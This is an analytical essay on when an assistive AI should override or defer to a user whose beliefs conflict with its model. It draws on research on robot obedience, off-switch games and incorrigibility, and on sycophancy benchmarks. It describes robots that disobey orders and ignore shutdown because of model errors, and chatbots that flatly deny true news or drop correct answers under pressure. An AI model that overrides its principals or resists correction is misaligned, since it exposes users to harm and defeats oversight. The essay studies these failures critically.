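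But nobody can observe what respondents think, and respondents usually gain nothing by being accurate. Researchers can reward accuracy with a scoring rule, for example by deducting the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A driver who believes the chance of collapse is 10% then loses least, on average, by saying so. The incentive is weak, because the average loss is 0.09 for answering 10% and 0.10 for answering 0%. As Manski notes, the rule also works only if people are neutral about risk and someone checks what happened. Checking is impossible on mornings when nobody crosses.

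The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Asking whether the risk is above 20% may make 20% seem reasonable. In Manski's survey, people gave the lowest and highest incomes they thought possible before answering further questions about income, which was meant to reduce this effect. Small probabilities need particular care. According to the survey's instructions, "2 or 5 percent" might mean almost no chance, but the better choice changes from the bridge to the road between those two values. Some people may not have a precise probability in mind, and Manski suggests letting them give a range. A driver who answers "somewhere between 2% and 15%" has given an honest answer that is compatible with either route.

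Even an honest and precise answer of 10% leaves false belief and learner error equally likely, because it describes only the driver's model. The learner should therefore ask what the driver has seen or heard. Suppose 60% of people who fear an unsound bridge can name a specific defect, but only 10% of those who fear a sound one can. Naming a defect then favors learner error by 6 to 1. More importantly, if the driver mentions a crack in the northern pier, an engineer can inspect it, and the result will not depend on whether the driver is honest, articulate or good with percentages.

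The learner can also ask again after giving the driver new information. In a later review, Manski urges researchers to measure how people revise their expectations after unexpected events. Suppose the learner shows the driver a month-old inspection report that found no defects. A driver who had only heard a rumor has good reason to lower the estimate from 10% to almost zero. A driver who saw a crack open last week has good reason to stay at 10%, but a stubborn driver would stay there too, so if the answer doesn't change, someone needs to inspect the pier again.

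## Overriding or deferring when the source of the mismatch is unknown

An inspection of the pier may take weeks, but the driver has to get to work tomorrow. If the assistant only gives advice, the driver can ignore a bad recommendation. Misjudging the source of the mismatch does more harm if the assistant also drives the car. When the driver tells it to take the road but the learner's model ranks the bridge higher, the assistant can either obey or take the bridge anyway.

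### What overriding gains and loses

The result of overriding the driver depends on which of the four explanations is true.

| Explanation | Bridge, at the true risk | Road | Gain from overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| Unusual preference | −2 | +4 | −6 |
| False belief | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| Learner error | −12 | −6 | −6 |

Suppose the learner has narrowed the explanations down to false belief and learner error, and let p be the probability of learner error. The expected gain from overriding is

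4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p,

which is positive only if p is below 40%. At even odds it is −1, so the car should take the road.

Whether the learner should override or defer depends on which of the four explanations the designer included. After one trip by road, the probabilities calculated earlier give overriding an expected loss of about 0.3 for the learner that rules out its own error and about 2.0 for the learner that allows for it. Both should defer, but the first only narrowly, and only because the driver might like the road. If the designer leaves out that possibility too, only noise and false belief remain, and overriding gains 4 under either. The learner then assigns probability 1 to a gain of 4, however many more trips the driver makes by road.

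Even a sensible question can make the outcome worse if the learner rules out its own error. Such a learner might ask which route the driver would prefer if the bridge were certain to hold. Suppose the driver still wants the road today but would take a bridge that was certain to hold. That answer rules out noise and an unusual preference, leaving only false belief, so the expected gain from overriding rises from −0.3 to 4 and the car takes the bridge. If the bridge is unsound, the driver ends up on it because they answered honestly. After the same answer, a learner that allows for its own error assigns equal probability to the driver's error and its own, so it defers.

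The table omits the driver's experience of being overruled. A driver who thinks the bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing will dislike being carried across it. If that experience lowers the driver's utility by 4 or more, overriding gains nothing even when the learner is right.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a collapse lowers the value of a trip by 10,000 instead of 100, a 10% risk of collapse makes the bridge worth −1,002. Overriding then loses 996 when the learner is wrong and still gains 4 when it is right, so the threshold falls from 40% to 0.4%. In the earlier example where one bridge in 1,000 is unsound, a local driver's fear raises that probability to about 1%, which justifies overriding at the original stakes but not at the larger ones.

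### What a question is worth

The car can also wait for more evidence. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected utility of acting after the answer minus the expected utility of acting now. An agent should ask only if this value exceeds the utility lost by asking.

At even odds between false belief and learner error, the best immediate choice is to defer, which gains 0. An answer that settled the matter would let the car take the bridge in the half of cases where it is sound and stay on the road otherwise. The expected gain is 0.5 × 4 = 2 minutes, so the answer is worth up to two minutes of the driver's time. Its value is highest, at 2.4 minutes, when the probability of learner error is at the 40% threshold.

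If getting such an answer costs 0.6, or 36 seconds, the best policy is:

| Probability of learner error | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Override |
| 10% to 85% | Ask |
| Above 85% | Defer |

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derived a pair of thresholds like this for LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut used an open email to estimate how likely the user was to want an appointment. It created one if the probability was high, asked the user if the probability was moderate, and otherwise did nothing. Users could set both thresholds. But LookOut's probabilities covered only what the user wanted, and a user could easily correct an unwanted appointment.

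Asking the driver what they have seen helps somewhat, though the answers cannot settle the matter. As in the earlier example, assume fearful drivers can name a defect 60% of the time when the bridge is unsound and 10% of the time when it is sound. If the two are equally likely, this driver will name no defect 65% of the time. In those cases the probability of learner error falls to 31%, and overriding gains 0.92 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.65 × 0.92, or about 0.6.

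At the higher stakes, the same question is worth nothing because the car will defer whatever the answer is. Even if the driver names no defect, the 31% probability is far above the 0.4% threshold. An inspection that settled the matter would still be worth 2.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a language-model assistant that makes this kind of calculation. It simulates the answers a user might give and asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting at once. In a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of their preferences. A system fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, asking often had no advantage over acting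 first. Acting first makes sense when the risk is a wrong answer or a wrong turn, but not when it is a collapse, which the driver couldn't correct afterwards.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and, under standard assumptions, does nearly as well as the mentor even when some errors are irreparable. However, the agent has to recognize which situations are unfamiliar, and a bridge that the car crossed many times before the cracks appeared will look familiar.

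Below the 40% threshold, the learner estimates that a conclusive answer is worth 6p. That value is zero for a learner that has ruled out its own error, so it never pays for an inspection.

### When a robot can do better than its orders

Milli and colleagues study this choice in a model where a person orders an action at each step and a robot decides whether to carry it out. They share the goal of benefiting the person, but only the person knows how much each feature of an action matters, so the robot has to learn this from the orders. The person is noisily rational. The paper divides value by β instead of multiplying, so its β is the inverse of the one used here.

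"Should Robots be Obedient?" measures a robot's success by how much more reward it can expect than a robot that follows every order. The paper proves that this advantage is never negative for a robot that has a correct model and picks the action with the highest expected reward, given all the orders so far. This is because the ordered action is always available, so the robot disobeys only when it expects another action to do better, and if its model is correct, those expectations are right on average.

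A robot that learns a person's preferences obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative. If the robot's model is correct, requiring it to obey gives up this gain.

Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with incorrect models, using 10 possible actions and a β of 2 in the paper's convention (0.5 in the usual one). Each robot chose the feature weights that best fit the orders. Robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than pure obedience. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than robots with the correct list, and still gained as much in the long run. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

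They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it finds the weights that best fit that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights. If its list of features is complete, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

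In the bridge example, suppose the bridge is unsound but the learner's map shows it as safe, and the driver orders the road ten mornings in a row. If the learner's only feature is travel time, at a fixed penalty of 1 per minute, it can never rank the road best. It therefore fails the test on all ten orders and correctly keeps obeying.

If the learner's model also has a feature for views of the river, which only the road has, a strong enough liking for the view explains all ten orders. The learner then passes the test even though its map is still wrong, and it starts to act on its own estimates. Later, roadworks close the road, and the driver orders an inland detour that also takes 6 minutes. The detour has no view, so no weight on views can explain this order. The learner disobeys and takes the unsound bridge.

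### Errors the learner does not question

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine when a robot has reason to let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or veto it. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a normal distribution, waiting is best when

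σ² · S > |μ| · C.

Here μ is the robot's estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance of that estimate. S is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's true value, averaged over the robot's uncertainty. C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess.

A robot that is certain of the value has σ² = 0, so it has no reason to wait for someone who might overrule it. The learner that considers only noise and false belief has this certainty. If it has settled on false belief as the explanation, it expects to gain 4 by taking the bridge at once. Proposing the bridge and waiting is worth only 0.01, because the learner expects the driver to veto it 99.75% of the time.

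Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want robots to be uncertain about what people value. That uncertainty may not help if the robot is wrong about the world. As they acknowledge in a footnote, a robot that knows someone's utility function exactly may still lack a key fact and choose an action the person knows would be disastrous.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that the guarantees in both papers fail when the error is in a part of the model that the robot does not question. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework in which a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's first example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which.

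In 10% of cases, a programming mistake has reversed a sign in the robot's reward formula, so it calculates +54 where the true value is −50. Both 2 and 54 are better than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. That action is harmful in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The robot can earn at most 2 in each of the remaining cases, which adds at most 1.9 to the average, so the expected value is negative. A robot that followed orders would average 1.5 if the person always ordered the better action.

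The faulty robot is uncertain about what the person wants, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but it is certain about the formula. The theorem of Milli and colleagues requires the robot's probabilities to be correct, and the sign error makes them wrong. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) similarly notes that such robots may ignore instructions if their prior is inaccurate or the person is less rational.

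The error in Carey's example is in the reward, not the dynamics, so the example isn't direct evidence about wrong maps. But a fixed map can have the same effect, because the learner will explain away any order that conflicts with it. The example also favors obedience, because the person already knows which action is better and the robot has nothing to add. It shows that the guarantee can fail badly, but it doesn't show that robots should always obey.

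### Why constant deference is not enough

If the driver's fear is groundless, a car that always obeys wastes 4 minutes each morning, or nearly 17 hours over 250 working days. In other cases, obedience is dangerous. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

In experiments with robot arms, assistance has both helped and hindered users. In the simulated study by Zurek and colleagues, assistance reduced effort and error compared with no assistance when the robot knew the goal. When people wanted to pour from a cup and the robot did not know that task, standard assistance pulled them toward the wrong place. The arm still moved more smoothly than without help, apparently because the assistance kept people from pouring at all, so an engineer who measured only smoothness would have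 counted this as an improvement. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) reports a similar problem, in which the system kept moving the arm back to a wrong location against the user's control.

The usual example in favor of disobedience is a guide dog that refuses to step into traffic when its handler cannot see the danger. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this as a game in which an assistant can block a person's action but cannot substitute another. Hornig and Mirsky find that the assistant should block harmful actions and allow the rest. They assume that the assistant can always tell which actions are harmful, but concede that real AI systems make mistakes.

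The analogy supports refusing an order more than replacing one. If the dog is wrong about the traffic, the handler usually loses a little time. A car that takes the bridge against the driver's order exposes the driver to a new danger if the map is wrong. Refusal can also be harmful, as in the "safety traps" Hornig and Mirsky describe, where the assistant keeps blocking harmful actions and the person never reaches the goal.

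Another option is to let the machine refuse but give the person the final say. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should give reasons for refusing, and that a user should be able to overrule a refusal made for the user's own safety but not one that protects other people. By this standard, a driver traveling alone could insist on the road, but could not order the car to speed past a school. They do not apply the rule consistently, because they also say that the handler of a robot guide dog should not be able to order it into the path of a car, even though the handler is the one in danger.

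Giving the driver the final say protects them from a wrong map only if the driver's control still works when the rest of the system is faulty. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module for shutdown commands, so that people can stop the machine even if its reward function or model of the world is wrong. Tests for particular errors can't replace this module. Carey notes that a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action would predict every order perfectly, pass Milli and colleagues' test, and then perform the bad action.

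A designer can also set the balance between overriding and deferring by looking at past disagreements. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes systems that hand a decision to a person when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence. A person can outperform even the best possible predictor if they have information it lacks. The designer of the bridge learner needs a record of how often drivers turned out to be right about bridges that someone later inspected, because confidence based on the learner's own map is no use here.

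If inspectors found the driver right in 15 of 50 similar disagreements, the estimated probability of learner error would be 30%. At the original stakes, that would favor overriding if the learner had ruled out an unusual preference and the driver did not much mind being overruled. If the loss from a collapse were 10,000, the designer would need evidence that drivers are right less than 0.4% of the time to justify overriding. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 750 inspected bridges, even if every driver had been wrong. Few designers will have such a record, so the car should take the road when a mistake could be that harmful and nobody has inspected the bridge.

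## Language models that disagree with a user about the facts

Most chatbots do not infer a reward function from a user's behavior, but they face the same problem when a user's statement conflicts with what they learned in training. Suppose a user asks for a route to work and mentions that the bridge closed in March. If the training data don't mention a closure, the user may be mistaken, or the data may be false or out of date. The statement is evidence of T_H, the user's model of the world. What the chatbot learned in training corresponds to T_R, and either may differ from T\*. The user may still have made a slip or have an unusual preference, but these are much less likely to explain a plain statement of fact than a turn onto the road.

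### A correct user who looked wrong

United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on January 3, 2026. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* recounts that the magazine Wired asked the free versions of several chatbots about it a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day. ChatGPT's reply included "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* quotes more of the reply, which attributed the user's "confusion" to causes such as sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

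This version of ChatGPT was trained on data that ended in September 2024, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). That data would contain no report of the capture whether or not it happened sixteen months later, so the missing report has a Bayes factor of 1, like the driver's trips by road. The only evidence against the user was that presidents are rarely captured. Suppose this gave the capture a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and that people would be 500 times more likely to ask about it if it had happened. The user's question would then raise the probability to about one third, which is too high to justify a flat denial and gives the model good reason to look it up.

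When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers attribute the earlier error to the automated routing that triggers a search for some questions and not others. The web had much more information about the capture by then, but two other chatbots had answered correctly on the first morning.

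Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested that reports of it came from misinformation. A company spokesperson said the system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which can lead it to use less computing power on an answer. The system may therefore have checked a true statement less because it looked suspicious.

Evidence from the user doesn't always correct a mistaken model. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 of the date, but had forgotten to switch on its search tool. Storyboard18 reported that the model's replies dismissed news articles, images and screenshots as fabrications. Once Karpathy turned search on, the model accepted the date.

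### How often models abandon correct answers

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 2,310 scripted disagreements. Each model answered a question, received a challenge such as "That's completely false", and replied. The models had no search or other tools. They kept their original claim in 65.0% of the 32,340 replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. The share of dropped claims ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for DeepSeek 7B.

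Two AI graders rated about 96% of the initial answers to factual questions as correct, so dropping a claim from those answers was nearly always a mistake. The overall figures also cover explanations and advice, which often have no single right answer.

A model's tone does not reliably show whether it has treated the user or itself as mistaken. The replies validated the user 85.1% of the time, for example with praise or an apology, but 58.7% of the replies with an explicit apology left the claim unchanged.

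The wording of the challenge has a large effect. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the answer, asserted a false one, insisted on it and finally appealed to authority. Eight small open models adopted the false answer in 51.7% to 95.9% of cases.

For three of these models, the researchers also compared a standard one-message contradiction with twelve alternatives that two people had written independently. The models adopted the false answer less often with the alternatives, by an average of 29.0 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 8B, 22.3 for Llama 3.2 3B and 13.2 for Qwen 3.5 4B. For the Qwen model, the rate for individual wordings ranged from 22.2 points below the standard wording's rate to 8.3 above it. Each comparison used only 23 to 37 questions, so the figures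 for single wordings are rough. Still, the same model could clearly look stubborn or pliable depending on which single wording a benchmark used.

Larger models show a similar dependence. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled replays with eleven frontier models, comparing each challenge with an identical conversation that left it out. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's verdict shifted 38.1 percentage points more often than in the unchallenged conversation when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the opposite opinion and 21.7 for the mild dispute. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of challenge were almost uncorrelated (−0.01).

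### How often models reject true statements

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that earlier work mostly tried to stop models from giving in to users. They measured how often four small open models gave up a right answer and how often they failed to correct a wrong one. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion.

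| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user claimed the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

A model may fail to correct an error because it misread the note or because the note didn't make the answer clear, rather than because it rejected the evidence. On one of the four datasets, no model corrected more than a fifth of its errors. The last two columns allow a fairer comparison because the notes had the same content. On a fact-checking dataset, Qwen3 8B corrected 81.2% of its errors after a reference note but only 45.6% after the user's version. Part of that drop may come from the words "I think", which make any claim sound less certain.

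Models are also less likely to accept new information about subjects they have probably seen often in training. *KARLA* (2026) describes tests in which accuracy on updated facts supplied in the prompt was 89.1% for the least popular subjects and 77.8% for the most popular. *ViAdminShift* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which models accepted a coherent document that contradicted their memory, but often gave the remembered answer when they received documents on both sides. The same conflict arises when a user corrects a well-known fact but older pages still give the outdated version.

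### Why one rate of agreement is not enough

Let Y be the share of cases in which a model gives up a correct answer to a mistaken user, and R the share in which it rejects a correction from a user who is right. If users are right in a proportion q of disagreements, the model ends up agreeing with them at a rate of

q(1 − R) + (1 − q)Y.

With q at 50%, three very different assistants get the same score:

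| Assistant | Y | R | Agrees with the user | Ends with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bad judge | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Accuracy after the disagreement is no better as a single score unless q is known. On the factual questions of Alnasser and colleagues, a model that never changed its answer would be right about 96% of the time. If users were right in 90% of disagreements, as they might be about last month's news, the same model would be right only 10% of the time.

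Published sycophancy figures have this ambiguity too. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, SycEval, with a reported overall sycophancy rate near 58%. Most of the answer changes counted in that rate went from a wrong answer to a right one.

On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang could tell whether a model changed a wrong answer to a correct one or the reverse. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51.1 points more often than correct ones, mostly after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, usually without showing any work. If they had only counted changed answers, both models would have appeared to be yielding to the user.

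Training that reduces one error can also increase the other. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure, which cut yielding on the fact-checking dataset by 32.9 points but also cut corrections after a reference note by 53.7 points. Training the model to accept evidence raised corrections on math problems by 15.0 points, but it also raised yielding by 11.7 points. Training for both goals at once helped on some datasets but did not remove the trade-off.

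Dutta and colleagues tried a different remedy. Whenever a model reversed its answer, they asked it again in two fresh conversations and kept the result only if both answers matched. The number of cases in which a false answer persisted fell from 2 to 0 out of 200. But on a separate set of 200 genuine corrections, correct final answers fell from 163 to 0, because the fresh conversations left out the user's evidence. The remedy would have looked like an improvement on a benchmark that tested only mistaken users.

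Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found a trade-off in 23 open models between keeping correct answers and accepting corrections. The challenges came from other AI models rather than users. When the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 71.0% on a test of factual recall. Results for five prompting methods meant to reduce this fell close to a single line, with models that kept more of their correct answers accepting fewer correct ones from the group. On the multiple-choice test, the strongest published method raised the share of correct answers kept by 7.9 points but lowered the share of correct answers accepted by 15.3 points.

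Asking the models to reason first improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer. It did not remove the trade-off on factual recall. A model also cannot work out by reasoning whether a president is in custody or a bridge closed last month, so it needs new information about recent events.

### Testing both errors together

In a good test, researchers first ask the model each question without challenging its answer, then sort the answers into right and wrong and sample, say, 500 of each. The user then disputes each right answer with a false claim and each wrong answer with a true one. The user is therefore right half the time (q = 50%), and with 500 cases per group, the margin of error on each rate is at most about 4 points. The researchers report Y and R separately, and anyone who knows how often users are right in a particular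 setting can combine the two rates using that value of q. A third group of cases, in which the user and the model are both wrong in different ways, would show whether a model can reject a bad correction without defending its own mistake.

Hussain and Nielbo used the same two groups of questions but did not fix their sizes. Planting an answer in the conversation would also fix the proportions. Huang and Zhang did this in some experiments, but found that models tend to shift back toward the answer they usually give, which can look like yielding to the user.

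True and false claims need the same wording and apparent support. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, mistaken users offered only pressure, while correct claims came with notes, so a model could get a perfect score by changing its answer whenever a note appeared. A fair test would give some mistaken users convincing but false notes, and some correct users no note.

Dutta and colleagues ran part of this comparison on 115 cases in which one of three small models had previously adopted a false answer. The models answered correctly in 110 cases after the user made an unsupported true claim, but in only 7 after an unsupported false one, so they almost always followed the user whether or not the user was right. Adding true evidence against the false claim raised the number of correct answers only to 33. The sample is not typical, because it includes only cases in which a model had already given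 in once, and the counts rely on automated labels.

Three further precautions would make the results easier to trust:

- Ask again without a challenge, as Huang and Zhang did, because some answers change by chance. In one arithmetic setting, Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers with no pressure at all.
- For events after training, include false reports as well as true ones. Otherwise, a model that believed every reported death or resignation would look perfect.
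- Recheck the answer key, since the test also needs a source for T\*. When Hu, Singh and colleagues checked the answers in three datasets of fast-changing facts, 76% of the errors they found were answers that had been true once.

### What search, documents and the date change

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with and without search in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%, but the small Qwen3 8B gained only 4.2 points. The main remaining problem for the two leading models was conflicting evidence, as they often found the page with the right answer and then followed another one. Choosing the newest page is unreliable because websites republish old claims and a recent page may answer a slightly different question.

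A model also has to use its search tool. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight frontier models on deaths and departures from office that happened after their training data ended, such as the death of the computer scientist Tony Hoare in March 2026. When asked directly whether such a person was alive, models set to high reasoning effort were right at least 96.5% of the time in nearly all configurations. The researchers also asked for suggestions that would naturally include the person, such as veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword. With the models' own search tools available, median accuracy on deaths was 27.5 points lower for these requests than for direct questions at high effort, and 40.5 points lower at low effort. In most failures that the researchers could trace, the model had never checked whether the person was alive.

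None of those users disagreed with the model, but the result is relevant to users who do. A user who objects that Hoare has died identifies a fact to check, and models almost always find such a fact when asked about it. The objection is therefore useful even if the model gives no weight to the user's word, as long as it prompts the model to search.

Giving a model the date can help even without a search. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which four small open models had learned both an old and a new officeholder but gave the old one. Adding a phrase such as "As of 2024" led the models to give the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases. But the researchers had selected cases in which a date was known to help, and these made up only 4% to 10% of the questions for which the models could produce the newer name. A date also cannot supply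 a fact missing from the training data.

It can, however, give a model reason to suspect that its memory is out of date, if the model takes account of when its training ended. Many models do not do this reliably. In *CANDY*'s (2025) Chinese fact-checking tests, models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time on average. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), the share of questions about events after the cutoff that models declined to answer ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

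A language model retrained on newer data may give the right answer itself and still endorse a user's outdated one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced an invented fact throughout a model's training data. The model started giving the new answer, but when asked to verify the old one, it still confirmed it as correct.

### What training on human ratings contributes

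The experiments above show what models answer when a user disagrees with them, but it is much less certain why. A common conjecture is that training on human ratings teaches models to side with users. This has some support, since Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user. Raters who hold a false belief could reward agreement with it without noticing.

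Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the conjecture on three open model families whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They ran three benchmarks of excessive agreement on each copy. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the benchmark in which users dispute a correct answer, it lowered the score for two of the three families.

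This is good evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in these models. Large commercial chatbots could differ, though, because these models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters and learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

The broader conjecture, that training on human ratings gives models a general tendency to treat either the user or themselves as mistaken, remains untested. Yang and colleagues measured excessive agreement but not the rejection of true corrections, so a lower score could mean that a model had become better at judging corrections or just more likely to reject them. Running the two-sided test on the same copies before and after preference training would show which had happened.
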